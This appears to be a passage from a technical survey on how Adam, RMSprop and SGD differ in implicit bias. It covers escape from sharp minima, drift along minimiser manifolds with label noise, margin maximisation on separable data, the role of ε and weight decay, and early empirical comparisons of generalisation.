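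Under Gaussian noise, the parameter leaves a basin by climbing its wall in many small steps, so the escape time grows exponentially with the height of the wall. Under Lévy noise, the parameter can clear the wall in a single jump, so the basin's width matters more. Zhou and colleagues illustrated this with the loss min(x², a(x − 1)²), which has basins at x = 0 and x = 1. Raising a narrows the second basin but barely changes the height of its wall. They simulated the SGD equation 1,000 times from x = 1, with 2,000 steps per run. The parameter escaped in 10.1% of runs with a = 150, in 65.6% with a = 500 and in every run with a = 100,000.

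Zhou and colleagues call a minimum flat if its basin has a large volume, roughly speaking, so a valley with one steep side can still count as flat. By this definition, both SGD and Adam leave sharp minima sooner than flat ones. They conclude that SGD leaves sharp minima faster than Adam and therefore ends at flatter ones, which they say explains SGD's better test performance.

Zhou and colleagues' main argument for this difference contains an error. Near a minimum, dividing by P makes Adam's jumps about equally large in every direction, while SGD's are large in a few directions and small in the rest. They compare the sets of jumps that fail to leave the basin, which are the ellipsoids yᵀHy ≤ c for Adam and yᵀΣHΣy ≤ c for SGD. The volume of an ellipsoid yᵀAy ≤ c is proportional to 1/√det A, but they take it to be proportional to det A. With H equal to the identity and Σ = diag(1, 0.01), their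 formula makes SGD's set 10,000 times smaller than Adam's. It is actually 100 times larger, because a jump in the weak direction has to be 100 times longer to leave the basin. By their criterion, SGD would therefore escape more slowly.

Their other arguments are also weak. They say that Adam's momentum average lightens the tails of the noise, but a weighted average of independent stable variables has the same tail index as the variables. They also point to Adam's smaller default learning rate, 0.001 against 0.01 for SGD, but Adam divides by P, so a smaller η need not produce shorter steps.

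### Leaving a basin by diffusion

In *Adaptive Inertia*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2020) keep Gaussian noise and reach a similar conclusion with a more convincing argument. They assume that the noise covariance near a minimum is H/B, so a direction with curvature h has noise variance h/B. They also assume that the noise is weak compared with the barrier height ΔL, and that the parameters settle into a nearly stationary distribution inside the basin before leaving it.

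Under these conditions the average escape time τ grows like e^(ΔL/T), where T is the temperature. In the solvable models, the temperature was ησ²/2 for SGD and ησ/2 for RMSprop. Substituting σ² = h/B gives the main terms in the formulas of Xie and colleagues:

SGD: log τ ≈ 2BΔL / (ηh)

Adam: log τ ≈ 2√B ΔL / (η√h)

The complete formulas also include the curvature at the saddle point through which the parameters leave.

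Suppose log τ is 20 for both algorithms at one minimum, and a second minimum has four times the curvature and an equally high barrier. At the sharper minimum, log τ falls to 5 for SGD and 10 for Adam, so the parameters leave it about 3.3 million times sooner with SGD and about 22,000 times sooner with Adam. Both algorithms favour flat minima, but Adam does so less strongly because dividing by √v removes part of the extra noise in sharp directions. Momentum leaves the exponent unchanged if the learning rate is adjusted to match.

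The same division helps Adam at saddle points, where the loss curves downwards in some directions. If one direction has a hundredth of the curvature of another, SGD's noise spreads the parameters from the saddle point a tenth as far along it, while Adam's spreads them equally far along both. Xie and colleagues use this to explain why Adam trains faster, which the escape times of Zhou and colleagues do not address. Xie's group also proposes an optimiser, Adai, that adapts each parameter's momentum instead of its learning rate, to keep SGD's tendency to find flat minima.

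This analysis uses an idealised Adam that divides by the square root of the full matrix of gradient products instead of only its diagonal. The theory therefore leaves out one of Adam's most distinctive properties, its dependence on the choice of axes.

Like the Lévy equation, the diffusion model has no bound on its distance from Adam, as Malladi and colleagues point out. An ordinary weak approximation would not be enough, because it covers only T/η or T/η² steps for a fixed T. In the diffusion model, log τ is proportional to 1/η, so the escape time eventually exceeds that range as η shrinks. Both theories also apply only to a basin with walls, and Zhou and colleagues assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction within it. A network with more parameters than it needs usually has directions in which the loss stays flat, with no barrier to cross.

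### Drifting along a valley floor

The loss ½h(y)x² has two parameters, x and y. It is zero wherever x = 0, and these points form the floor of a valley. The curvature across the valley, h(y), varies along it. The slope in y is ½h′(y)x², which is zero on the valley floor. But noise keeps moving x from side to side, so x² has a positive average, V. The average slope in y is then ½h′(y)V, and y moves towards lower curvature. Oscillation has the same effect in the central flow.

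The size of V depends on the optimiser. Suppose that the training procedure adds a fresh random error with variance κ to the target at every step, which is known as label noise. The gradient noise in x then has variance κh. The formulas from the solvable models give V = ηκ/2 for SGD and V = η√κ/(2√h) for RMSprop, so the average slopes in y are

SGD: (ηκ/4) h′

RMSprop: (η√κ/4) h′/√h = (η√κ/2) (√h)′

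SGD therefore descends h, and RMSprop descends √h. Both select the same minimum when there is a single curvature, but with several, the square root changes how large an increase in one curvature offsets a given reduction in another.

The drift is slow. SGD moves y by η times the average slope, or η²κh′/4 per step. With η = 0.001 and κ = h′ = 1, moving y by one unit takes four million steps, while reaching the valley floor takes only a few thousand if h = 1. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) uses this difference in speed to derive a "slow equation" for SGD, which leaves out the fast approach and describes only the motion along the manifold. The equation remains accurate for about η⁻² steps.

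For SGD, the effect also appears in the finite-step analysis of Cattaneo and Shigida. Their memory correction for SGD with momentum, averaged over the order of the batches, contains a penalty on the gradient noise variance. With momentum defined as in Adam and set to 0.9, this penalty is 0.24η tr(Σ), compared with 0.25η tr(Σ) for the penalty that corresponds to the drift under label noise.

### The slow equation for Adam

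Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, extend the slow equation to Adam, RMSprop and several related optimisers. The main difficulty is that P changes while the parameters drift. To separate the two motions, they project θ onto the manifold by following the flow dθ/dt = −P⁻¹∇L, with P held at its current value, until it reaches a minimum ζ. They then derive an equation for ζ and v together. With one unit of time for every η⁻² steps, and leaving out some detail in the projection, it is

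dζ = Π( (P⁻¹Σ^½)∥ dW − ½ P⁻¹∇⟨H, C⟩ dt )

dv = c₂(diag(Σ) − v) dt

Π keeps ζ on the manifold, and ∥ denotes the part of the noise along it. C is the covariance of θ around ζ, divided by η, and is held fixed in the differentiation. The second term is the curvature penalty of the central flow, with C now determined by noise. The constant c₂ = (1 − β2)/η² is the same as in Malladi and colleagues' equations.

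Those earlier equations also cover T/η² steps, but their batch size shrinks with η. The noise therefore grows as η gets smaller and slows the descent, which takes all T/η² steps. Li and colleagues keep the batch size fixed, so descent to the manifold takes on the order of (1/η) log(1/η) steps. The parameters then drift along the manifold for the remaining η⁻² or so steps.

The theorem requires 1 − β2 to be proportional to η², so that P and ζ change at the same pace. P would change too quickly for the proof to work if β2 were much further from 1, and would hardly change at all if β2 were much closer to 1. At the default settings c₂ is 1,000, so v adjusts to the noise level almost immediately. The theorem also assumes that β1 is at most some constant below 1, such as 0.9. Momentum then averages over too few steps to affect the drift, so RMSprop and Adam have the same slow equation.

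The analysis also assumes that the loss is smooth, the batch gradients are bounded, and the manifold is smooth and bounded, with the same number of curved directions everywhere. Training must start close enough to the manifold and use a constant learning rate. Li and colleagues also require P⁻¹ to depend smoothly on v all the way down to v = 0. Adam's 1/(√v + ε) is not smooth there, because the slope of √v is infinite at zero. Malladi and colleagues' argument that v stays above a known lower bound if it starts positive could probably close this gap.

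Under these assumptions the slow equation is a weak approximation for T/η² steps, with an error of order η^0.25 up to logarithmic factors. The proof divides the drift into groups of about η^(−1.25) steps, or 5,600 steps at η = 0.001, so that the fluctuations across the valley settle within each group while ζ moves only a little. There are about η^(−0.75) groups, and each adds an error of order η. The error bound shrinks slowly, since η has to be 16 times smaller to halve it. At η = 0.001, η^0.25 is still 0.18, and the bound multiplies this by an unknown constant.

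The theorem does not cover weight decay, so it does not apply to AdamW. This omission is serious because weight decay moves each parameter θ by ηwθ per step, which is of order η, while the drift is of order η². With η = 0.001 and w = 0.1, weight decay shrinks a parameter of size 1 by 0.0001 per step, while the drift is on the scale of 0.000001. Unless w is very small, weight decay would probably dominate the motion along the manifold.

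### Two measures of sharpness

Label noise simplifies the slow equation by removing its Brownian term. At a minimum where the model fits the training data exactly, the noise covariance is a multiple of the Hessian, Σ = κH, as in linear regression. Directions along the manifold have no curvature, so they have no noise either.

Across the valley, the balance between descent and noise gives C = (κ/2)P⁻¹. The average slope that noise creates, again divided by η, is then

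½∇⟨H, C⟩ = (κ/4) Σⱼ (1/Pⱼ) ∇Hⱼⱼ

For SGD every Pⱼ is 1, so this is (κ/4)∇tr(H), a multiple of the gradient of the Hessian's trace. For Adam, v comes to rest at κ diag(H). With a negligible ε, Pⱼ = √(κHⱼⱼ), and the average slope becomes

(√κ/4) Σⱼ ∇Hⱼⱼ / √Hⱼⱼ = (√κ/2) ∇ Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ

Li and colleagues have κ/2 where this derivation has κ/4, which changes the speed of the drift but not where it stops. SGD can therefore stop only where tr(H) is stationary along the manifold, and Adam only where tr(Diag(H)^½), the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, is stationary. P also rescales Adam's movement, but this changes only the route and speed.

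The two measures rank Hessians differently:

| Hessian | tr(H) | tr(Diag(H)^½) |
|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| The same, rotated by 45 degrees | 4 | 2.83 |
| diag(7, 0) | 7 | 2.65 |

Rotation turns diag(4, 0) into a matrix with 2 in every position. The eigenvalues and trace stay the same, but Adam's measure rises because the curvature is now spread over two parameters. The measure even ranks diag(7, 0) below the rotated matrix, although diag(7, 0) has higher curvature. Adam's measure therefore favours curvature concentrated in a few parameters. In full-batch training, the central flow of RMSprop also favoured curvature aligned with the parameter axes.

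Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a loss whose minima form an ellipse:

L = ½( (x + y)²/(2a²) + (y − x)²/(2b²) − 1 − δ )²

The label noise δ is 0.5 or −0.5 at random. In their simulations, SGD moved to the tips of the ellipse, while Adam stopped closer to one of the axes. With a = 2 and b = 1, the two measures predict these positions:

| Position | tr(H) | tr(Diag(H)^½) |
|---|---|---|
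| (1.41, 1.41), a tip | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| (0.95, 1.58) | 1.60 | 1.26 |

The two measures can agree. In the earlier example L = ½(3/2 − 2θ₁θ₂)², tr(H) is 4(θ₁² + θ₂²) and Adam's measure is 2(|θ₁| + |θ₂|). Along the positive branch of minima, both are lowest at θ₁ = θ₂ ≈ 0.87. With label noise, Adam would therefore slowly drift back towards the flattest minimum, even though the lag in v had pushed it towards a sharper one as the loss fell. Li and colleagues present their result as complementary to the anti-regularisation that Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida found, since it concerns noisy training over a longer horizon.

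At Adam's preferred point on the ellipse, the Hessian entry for x is zero. The square root has a kink there, so the gradient of the measure does not exist and the condition for a resting point does not strictly apply. A positive ε removes the kink. Each term √Hⱼⱼ in the measure then becomes

√Hⱼⱼ − (ε/√κ) ln(1 + √(κHⱼⱼ)/ε)

When √(κHⱼⱼ) is much smaller than ε, this is approximately proportional to Hⱼⱼ, as in SGD's measure.

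### Other exponents and shared denominators

To vary the measure, Li and colleagues define AdamE, which divides by v^λ + ε instead of √v + ε. The same calculation gives the measure tr(Diag(H)^(1−λ)). Setting λ = ½ gives Adam, and λ = 0 gives SGD with momentum.

Some optimisers save memory by sharing one second-moment average within a block of parameters. Adam-mini does this for blocks of weights, and Adalayer for whole layers. Their measure is the sum over blocks of

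√(number of parameters in the block × trace of the block's Hessian)

If both parameters of the example belong to one block, the measure is 2.83 for both diag(4, 0) and its rotated version. Rotation within a block no longer changes the measure, but the division of curvature between blocks does. If one block contains all the parameters, the measure is lowest exactly where tr(H) is lowest.

Shampoo, which preconditions the rows and columns of a weight matrix separately, apparently drifts consistently along the manifold without minimising any particular kind of sharpness. Li and colleagues argue that this drift is not the gradient of any function, even when the Hessian is diagonal.

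### Recovering a sparse vector

Adam's measure is useful if the best solution has few non-zero parameters in the coordinates that Adam rescales. Li and colleagues test this with a diagonal linear network, which predicts ⟨z, w⟩ from an input z. Each weight is wᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ², and training adjusts pᵢ and qᵢ. The true weight vector has 10,000 entries, of which 50 are non-zero, and each input entry is randomly 1 or −1. There are far fewer than 10,000 training examples, so many weight vectors fit them exactly.

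In this network, the diagonal Hessian entries at a minimum are 4pᵢ² and 4qᵢ². If pᵢ and qᵢ are both non-zero, both can shrink without changing wᵢ, so either measure is lowest when one of them is zero. What remains is

tr(H) = 4 Σᵢ |wᵢ|

tr(Diag(H)^½) = 2 Σᵢ √|wᵢ|

Minimising the sum of absolute values is a standard way to find sparse vectors, and minimising the sum of their square roots favours sparsity more strongly. Splitting a weight of 4 into two weights of 2 leaves the first sum unchanged but raises the sum of square roots from 2 to 2.83.

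Li and colleagues trained models with each optimiser on increasing numbers of examples, with label noise, until the training and test losses had levelled off. They tried several learning rates for both optimisers and several values of β2 for Adam. With Adam, the test loss dropped abruptly to almost zero at about 420 examples, while with SGD it fell more gradually.

The result fits the prediction but does not establish that the square root caused the difference. AdamE recovered the vector just as abruptly with small values of λ, and the values tested went down to 0.01. At that value, splitting a weight in two raises the measure by only 0.7%, compared with 41% for Adam, so if the exponent were the main cause, AdamE should behave almost like SGD. AdamE with λ = 0 would have been a useful control because it keeps the momentum but removes the rescaling.

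Sparse recovery theory also suggests this. With random inputs of this kind, exactly minimising Σ|wᵢ| starts to recover a vector with 50 non-zero entries out of 10,000 at about 355 examples, and the transition is abrupt. At 420 examples, SGD would therefore have recovered the vector if it had reached the minimum of its own measure, Σ|wᵢ|. SGD may have fallen behind because its drift was too slow or stopped early, in which case Adam's advantage would be its speed rather than its choice of measure.

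The theory also shows where Adam can stop, but not that it reaches the global minimum of Σ√|wᵢ|. This function has many local minima, and Adam could stop at any of them. The results for SGD are stronger. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* proves that SGD recovers the sparse vector from a number of examples proportional to the number of non-zero entries times the logarithm of the dimension. In another setting, *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that SGD with label noise comes close to the global minimum of tr(H) in about η⁻² steps. Li and colleagues prove no such result for Adam.

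### Recovering a low-rank matrix

Adam did worse in a second experiment, where the task was to recover a low-rank matrix from linear measurements by training a product of several matrices with label noise. Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023) had already explained why SGD should succeed at this task in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*. They showed that if the measurements approximately preserve the size of low-rank matrices, then for products of two or more matrices, minimising tr(H) is roughly equivalent to minimising the product's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which favours low rank.

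Li and colleagues tested products of two and of five matrices, running SGD with the settings of Gatmiry and colleagues and Adam with η = 0.001, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999. In both cases, Adam reduced tr(Diag(H)^½) sharply while tr(H) remained high. Adam's training error was similar to SGD's, but its test error was higher. These results support the claim that Adam does not minimise tr(H).

Li and colleagues suggest that Adam generalised worse because its measure does not necessarily favour low rank, but this explanation is doubtful for two matrices. The product W₂W₁ is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each hidden unit. Under the assumption of Gatmiry and colleagues, the Hessian entry for a weight on one side of a hidden unit is roughly proportional to the squared length of the unit's weight vector on the other side. Adam's measure therefore sums the lengths of these weight vectors, with a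 fixed factor for each side. For a given product, its lowest possible value is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the singular values. This sum is 2 for a rank-one matrix with singular value 4 and 2.83 for a rank-two matrix with singular values 2 and 2, although both have a nuclear norm of 4. Minimising Adam's measure exactly would favour low rank more strongly than minimising SGD's.

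Adam probably did not get close to that minimum. Its solution had a lower measure than SGD's, but this is weak evidence, because rotating the hidden units can raise the measure of SGD's solution without changing the product. The measure also has many local minima, and the experiment used only one learning rate for Adam. The learning-rate schedule may matter too, as it did for SignSGD in Singh's matrix experiment.

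## Separable classification: the margin that Adam maximises in the long run

The logistic loss, the usual loss for classification, never reaches its lowest value at finite parameters, so it has no minimiser manifold. Take a linear classifier with weights θ, which predicts a label of 1 or −1 from the sign of θ·x, where x lists an example's features. Its loss on an example with label y is ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u = yθ·x is positive when the prediction is correct. The data are separable if some θ gets every training example right. Doubling such a θ doubles every u and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training. The direction of θ, which alone determines the predictions, can still converge.

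The margin of θ is the smallest u in the training set divided by the length of θ. With ordinary Euclidean length, the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. If length instead means the largest absolute value of any coordinate of θ, the margin is still the distance to the nearest example, but distance is measured by adding up the absolute differences in each feature.

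Suppose the training set is a single example, x = (4, 1), with label 1. For weights (a, b), u = 4a + b.

| Direction of the weights | Margin, ordinary length | Margin, largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 4.12 | 4.25 |
| (1, 1) | 3.54 | 5 |

As in the regression example 2a + b = 5, gradient descent from zero moves along the input, here (4, 1), while sign descent moves along (1, 1). Each method maximises the margin for its own measure of length. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent does this for any norm on separable data. Sign-like methods had no such simple rule in regression, because training stops at a finite point that depends on the path. With separable data, the weights move so far that the starting point and the early steps stop mattering.

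A fixed preconditioner P determines how the margin is measured, with the squared length of θ given by Σᵢ Pᵢθᵢ². Adam's eventual direction therefore depends on how P changes as the gradients vanish.

### When P becomes constant

*The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2020) gives the first general result, for RMSprop and Adam without momentum and with the stabiliser ε kept. Once the network classifies the training data correctly, the gradients and v shrink towards zero, leaving only ε in the denominator. P then has the same value in every coordinate, and both algorithms become gradient descent. AdaGrad sums all past squared gradients, so its P tends to a constant with unequal entries that depend on the starting point.

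The theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by a positive c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. For RMSprop and Adam, any limiting direction of the parameters satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin measured in ordinary (Euclidean) length. A point that satisfies these conditions is called a KKT point. It may not have the largest margin, because the problem is non-convex for a network.

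Wang, Meng and colleagues conclude that ε matters for generalisation as well as for numerical stability. Their theorem supports this only in the limit of infinite training time. In their test on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, AdaGrad had the smallest margin and the lowest test accuracy, but comparing it with RMSprop and Adam does not isolate the effect of ε.

### When ε is negligible

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) shows that, for linear classifiers, full-batch Adam with ε set to zero maximises the ℓ∞ margin in the long run. This margin measures the size of the weight vector by its largest absolute coordinate. The result requires β1 ≤ β2, learning rates that fall to zero but sum to infinity, and an initial gradient that is non-zero in every coordinate. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (Fan, Schmidt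 and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the result to more than two classes.

The argument is simplest for the exponential loss e^(−u), averaged over the examples, where u is an example's margin before dividing by the size of the weights. As the learning rate falls with β1 and β2 fixed, Adam again approaches sign descent. Let γ be the largest margin that every example can reach when no weight exceeds 1 in size. Then some direction with no entry above 1 in size raises every u at a rate of at least γ, so it lowers the loss L at a rate of at least γL. Sign descent lowers the loss at least as fast as any such direction. After steps whose learning rates add up to s, the loss is therefore at most about e^(−γs), and every u is at least γs minus a constant. No weight can have moved further than s, so the smallest u divided by the size of the largest weight approaches γ as s grows.

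The last step of the argument needs more care for Adam, because at the default settings a single update can be as large as about seven times η when gradients have been growing in a particular pattern. Zhang and colleagues show that such large updates cannot persist, so the average movement is still at most η per update.

If the learning rate falls like t^(−a), the bound on the remaining margin gap shrinks like t^(−a/2) for a below 2/3 and like t^(−(1−a)) for a between 2/3 and 1. With a = 1, the bound shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving it means squaring the number of steps. Gradient descent at a constant learning rate is about as slow, because its steps shrink with the gradient. These are worst-case bounds, and a = 0.3 gave the fastest convergence in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

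In one experiment, Adam and gradient descent ran for a million steps on 50 random points in 50 dimensions. Adam approached the largest-coordinate margin with both ε = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent approached the ordinary margin. The dataset was chosen from ten because it had the biggest difference between the two directions, so the contrast is clear but may be larger than usual.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the result to smooth homogeneous networks in continuous time. The output of these networks grows like the L-th power of the parameters' size, and the learning rate now has to fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), which is 1/√t for L = 2. Because of this growth, the same movement changes the gradient by a larger factor in a deeper network, so the learning rate has to decay faster to keep that factor close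 to one over the period that the moving averages cover.

If the direction of the parameters converges and the limiting margin is positive, the limit is a KKT point for the largest-coordinate margin. Both conditions are assumptions, but they looked reasonable in a test on 2,048 MNIST digits, where the parameters stayed closely aligned with their final direction for the second half of training. Signum, which takes the sign of a momentum average, reached the largest margin by that measure, followed by Adam. Networks with ordinary ReLU behaved similarly, although the smoothness assumption excludes them.

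### One example per step

Small batches can change which margin Adam maximises, even with ε = 0. With one example per step, v approaches the average of the squared individual gradients instead of the square of the full gradient. The noise does not fade relative to the full gradient, since each example's gradient shrinks along with its loss.

Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, construct a dataset that shows the effect at its most extreme. Within each example, every feature has the same absolute value. Their test case is

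(1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3), (4, −4, 4, −4)

with all labels equal to 1. Each squared gradient is then equal in every coordinate, so v is too, and the preconditioner is a multiple of the identity. What remains is gradient descent with changing weights on the examples, and Baek and colleagues prove that it maximises the ordinary margin. The proof assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the learning rate falls like t^(−a) with a above 2/3 and at most 1. In this case the ordinary margin is largest for weights in the direction (19, 13, 11, 5). Full-batch Adam instead favours directions such as (8, 8, 7, 1), whose largest-coordinate margin is 3 instead of 2.53.

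For general data they analyse a simplified algorithm that approximates Adam when β2 is close to 1. It takes the steps

−η ∇L / √(Σⱼ (∇Lⱼ)²)

in each coordinate, where Lⱼ is the loss on example j. If the weights and the steps converge in direction, the limit has the form

θᵢ ∝ Σⱼ cⱼxⱼᵢ / √(Σⱼ cⱼ²xⱼᵢ²)

with each xⱼ multiplied by its label. The numbers cⱼ are non-negative, add up to one, and are zero except for the examples nearest the boundary. This is the direction with the largest margin for a fixed P whose entries are the square roots in the denominator. The difficulty is that P depends on the cⱼ, which depend on the solution. Baek and colleagues guess the cⱼ, solve the margin problem, read off new values and repeat. This settled within 20 rounds in their tests, though they have no proof that it always does.

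If only one example lies nearest the boundary, the formula reduces to xᵢ/|xᵢ| and all the weights have equal size, so the single example (4, 1) still leads to (1, 1). Experiments confirmed the equal sizes on data such as (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 2, 0.1, 0.1). On ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam with one example per step converged to the predicted direction, which was neither of the two standard ones.

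Larger batches gradually moved the result towards the full-batch direction. Lowering β2 to 0.5 or 0.1 made the prediction inaccurate. Signum keeps the largest-coordinate margin at any batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1, because it then averages gradients over the whole dataset before taking signs. Baek and colleagues suggest that Adam's loss of this geometry with small batches may explain why its advantage over SGD shrinks there. The evidence for this explanation so far comes only from linear classifiers.

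### How long before ε changes the classifier

In full-batch training on separable data, any positive ε eventually dominates v, so the two conflicting long-run results describe the same algorithm at different times. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) work out when Adam's steps start to resemble those of gradient descent and when, much later, the classifier's direction has changed.

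The example (4, 1) shows both. For simplicity, the calculation omits the running averages, as Ghane and colleagues did, and uses η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

| Steps | Weights | Ratio b/a |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | (3.7, 3.6) | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | (4.7, 4.0) | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | (6.0, 4.3) | 0.72 |
| 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | (11.2, 5.6) | 0.50 |

The gradients reach the size of ε after about 3,800 steps. From then on the weights move along (4, 1), and the ratio should fall to 0.25. But the weights have already grown to a size proportional to ln(1/ε), and they have to travel a similar distance again to change direction. This takes many steps, because the distance gradient descent covers on this loss grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps.

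Fan and Szepesvári prove this pattern for full-batch Adam with a learning rate that falls like t^(−a). The steps behave differently once the learning rates add up to about ln(1/ε)/γ, which is 3.7 in the example, where γ = 5. A constant rate of 0.001 reaches that total in 3,700 steps, while 0.001/√t needs about 3.4 million. The number of steps needed to get a fixed fraction of the way to the ordinary margin grows like a power of 1/ε when a is below 1, and exponentially in such a power when a = 1. The theorem requires a to be above 1/3, so it does not cover constant learning rates.

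They also trained a small ReLU network to tell 3s from 6s using 100 MNIST images, a constant learning rate of 0.003 and β2 = 0.99. Training accuracy reached 100% within about ten steps.

| ε | Steps until updates resemble gradient descent | Gap to the ordinary margin left after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,106 | 50% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2,970 | 70% |
| 10⁻¹² | 4,808 | 78% |

All figures are medians over eight runs, and the gap is measured between reference runs of sign descent and gradient descent. The first two intervals between the step counts are 1,864 and 1,838 steps. At β2 = 0.99, √v takes 1,833 steps to fall by a factor of 10,000, so the decay of v probably set the timing. With the default β2 = 0.999, the same change would take around 30,000 steps at ε = 10⁻⁸.

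Zhang and colleagues defended setting ε to zero because practitioners seldom train until v is that small. This is doubtful on small separable problems, where a few thousand steps can be enough for v to shrink that far. Their conclusion still holds, but because the direction of the classifier lags so far behind. In language-model training, the text is never fully predictable, so the loss stays well above zero and neither limit describes where the weights are heading.

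Changing ε during training can produce the directions in between. *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent* (2026) proves for the exponential loss, without running averages, that the rate at which ε shrinks determines the limiting classifier. For the example (4, 1), if ε shrinks like e^(−3.7s), where s is the sum of the learning rates so far, the gradients shrink at the same rate as ε and the weights settle in the direction (8, 5). A faster decay moves the limiting direction towards (1, 1), and a slower one moves it towards (4, 1).

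### AdamW and the box

Weight decay stops the weights from growing without limit. Combined with sign descent, an AdamW step with decay w is

θ ← (1 − ηw)θ + ηw(−sign(∇L)/w)

This moves θ a fraction ηw of the way towards a corner of the box in which every parameter lies between −1/w and 1/w, namely the corner where the loss would be lowest if its slope were the same everywhere. This is the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimises a convex loss inside the box. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW without ε converges, it converges to a KKT point of this constrained problem. For separable data and a large box, the minimiser lies close to the direction that maximises the largest-coordinate margin, which agrees with the result for Adam.

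With w = 0.1 the box extends to 10, and the weights for the example (4, 1) would end at the corner (10, 10) if the usual ε did not prevent it. The gradient at that corner would be about 10⁻²², and ε dominates the denominator long before the gradient becomes that small. If we repeat the calculation without running averages, using η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the weights come to rest near (4.6, 1.7) and get close to this point within about 30,000 steps. Weight decay erases the old weights, so the change of direction that would take Adam 10¹⁵ steps takes AdamW a few multiples of 1/(ηw). In practice, ε may therefore matter more for AdamW than the margin theorems for Adam suggest, provided that the gradients do become small enough.

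Xie and Li assume convergence, which is not guaranteed. Wang and Ning (2026) study it in *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW*, with a positive ε and fixed weight decay w. They use the η-limit equations without the Brownian term, so noise enters only through S(θ), the average squared batch gradient that v approaches. Resting points satisfy ∇L = −w(√S + ε)θ, so they are generally not minima of the loss. Since S is at least (∇L)², every parameter at a resting point lies inside the box, and noise pulls it further in, as in the solvable models.

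Wang and Ning prove that, for small enough decay and under conditions that include S staying positive, the path remains bounded and approaches a surface whose dimension equals the number of flat directions at the nearby critical points of the loss. If the critical points are isolated and have at most one flat direction, the path converges to a single point. With two flat directions it can keep moving forever, even on a strictly convex loss with a unique minimum. In their example, S, and therefore the preconditioner, varies across the flat plane, and the resulting force pushes the parameters around the minimum instead of into it. A position-dependent P allowed the same circulation in the solvable models.

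Large networks usually have many flat directions, so we can learn little about them from the convergence theorem. The equations also leave out the random drift along the manifold. Wang and Ning report that Su and colleagues (2026) found unstable resting points for AdamW with exact gradients, so the problem does not depend on noise.

### When a larger margin helps

A large margin protects against small changes in the input, but the optimiser's measure of length determines which changes count as small. Whether a large margin improves test error depends on the data. If new inputs have two independent Gaussian features with equal variance, a linear classifier's error rate is the angle between its weight vector and the true direction, divided by 180 degrees.

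| True direction | Error of (4, 1) | Error of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), only the first feature matters | 7.8% | 25% |
| (1, 1), both matter equally | 17.2% | 0% |

The largest-coordinate margin favours classifiers that use many features about equally. It suits a target that depends on many features and does badly when most features are irrelevant. Fan and Szepesvári make the same point about late training, where the slow shift towards the ordinary margin can raise or lower test accuracy long after the training error has reached zero. A delayed rise in test accuracy is known as grokking.

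The preference for spread-out weights is also the opposite of Adam's behaviour near zero loss with label noise, where its sharpness measure favoured sparse solutions in a diagonal linear network. The two settings differ in loss, noise and parameterisation, so neither result establishes Adam's bias in general.

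## Comparisons of trained networks: does the geometry explain test performance?

The regression models, the slow equation and the margin theorems all predict that Adam and SGD reach different solutions. In the small examples, the dataset determined which solution did better on new data. Experiments on real networks suggest the same, although for some years many researchers believed that adaptive methods simply generalise worse.

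### The early case against adaptive methods

That belief comes in large part from *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* by Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), who constructed a least-squares problem with labels 1 and −1. The first feature equals the label, and the next two are always 1. Each example labeled 1 also has one feature that is zero in every other example, and each example labeled −1 has five such features. Only the first feature is useful on new data.

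With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples and zero initial weights, gradient descent ends with a weight of 0.966 on the first feature and 0.013 on each constant feature, and it classifies all new examples correctly. AdaGrad, RMSprop and Adam with ε = 0 also fit the training data exactly, but every weight has absolute value ¼. A new negative example then scores −¼ + ¼ + ¼ = ¼, so it is misclassified as positive.

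These weights are equal for the same reason as those in the solution (5/3, 5/3) of 2a + b = 5. Dividing by √v moves the weight of a feature that occurs once as far as the weight of one that occurs everywhere. The example proves that this can make test performance very poor, but a target that depended equally on many features would favour the adaptive methods.

Wilson and colleagues also trained four networks, tuning only the initial learning rate and its decay. On CIFAR-10, the best test error was 7.65% with SGD and 9.60% with RMSprop, the best adaptive method. The adaptive methods also ended with higher training error, so the gap in test error may not come from generalisation alone. The differences on other tasks were often small. In one sentence-parsing task, SGD's best score was 91.24 and Adam's was 91.11, which Adam reached after 6 epochs. A second parser gives better evidence of a difference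 in generalisation, because Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst perplexity on held-out data.

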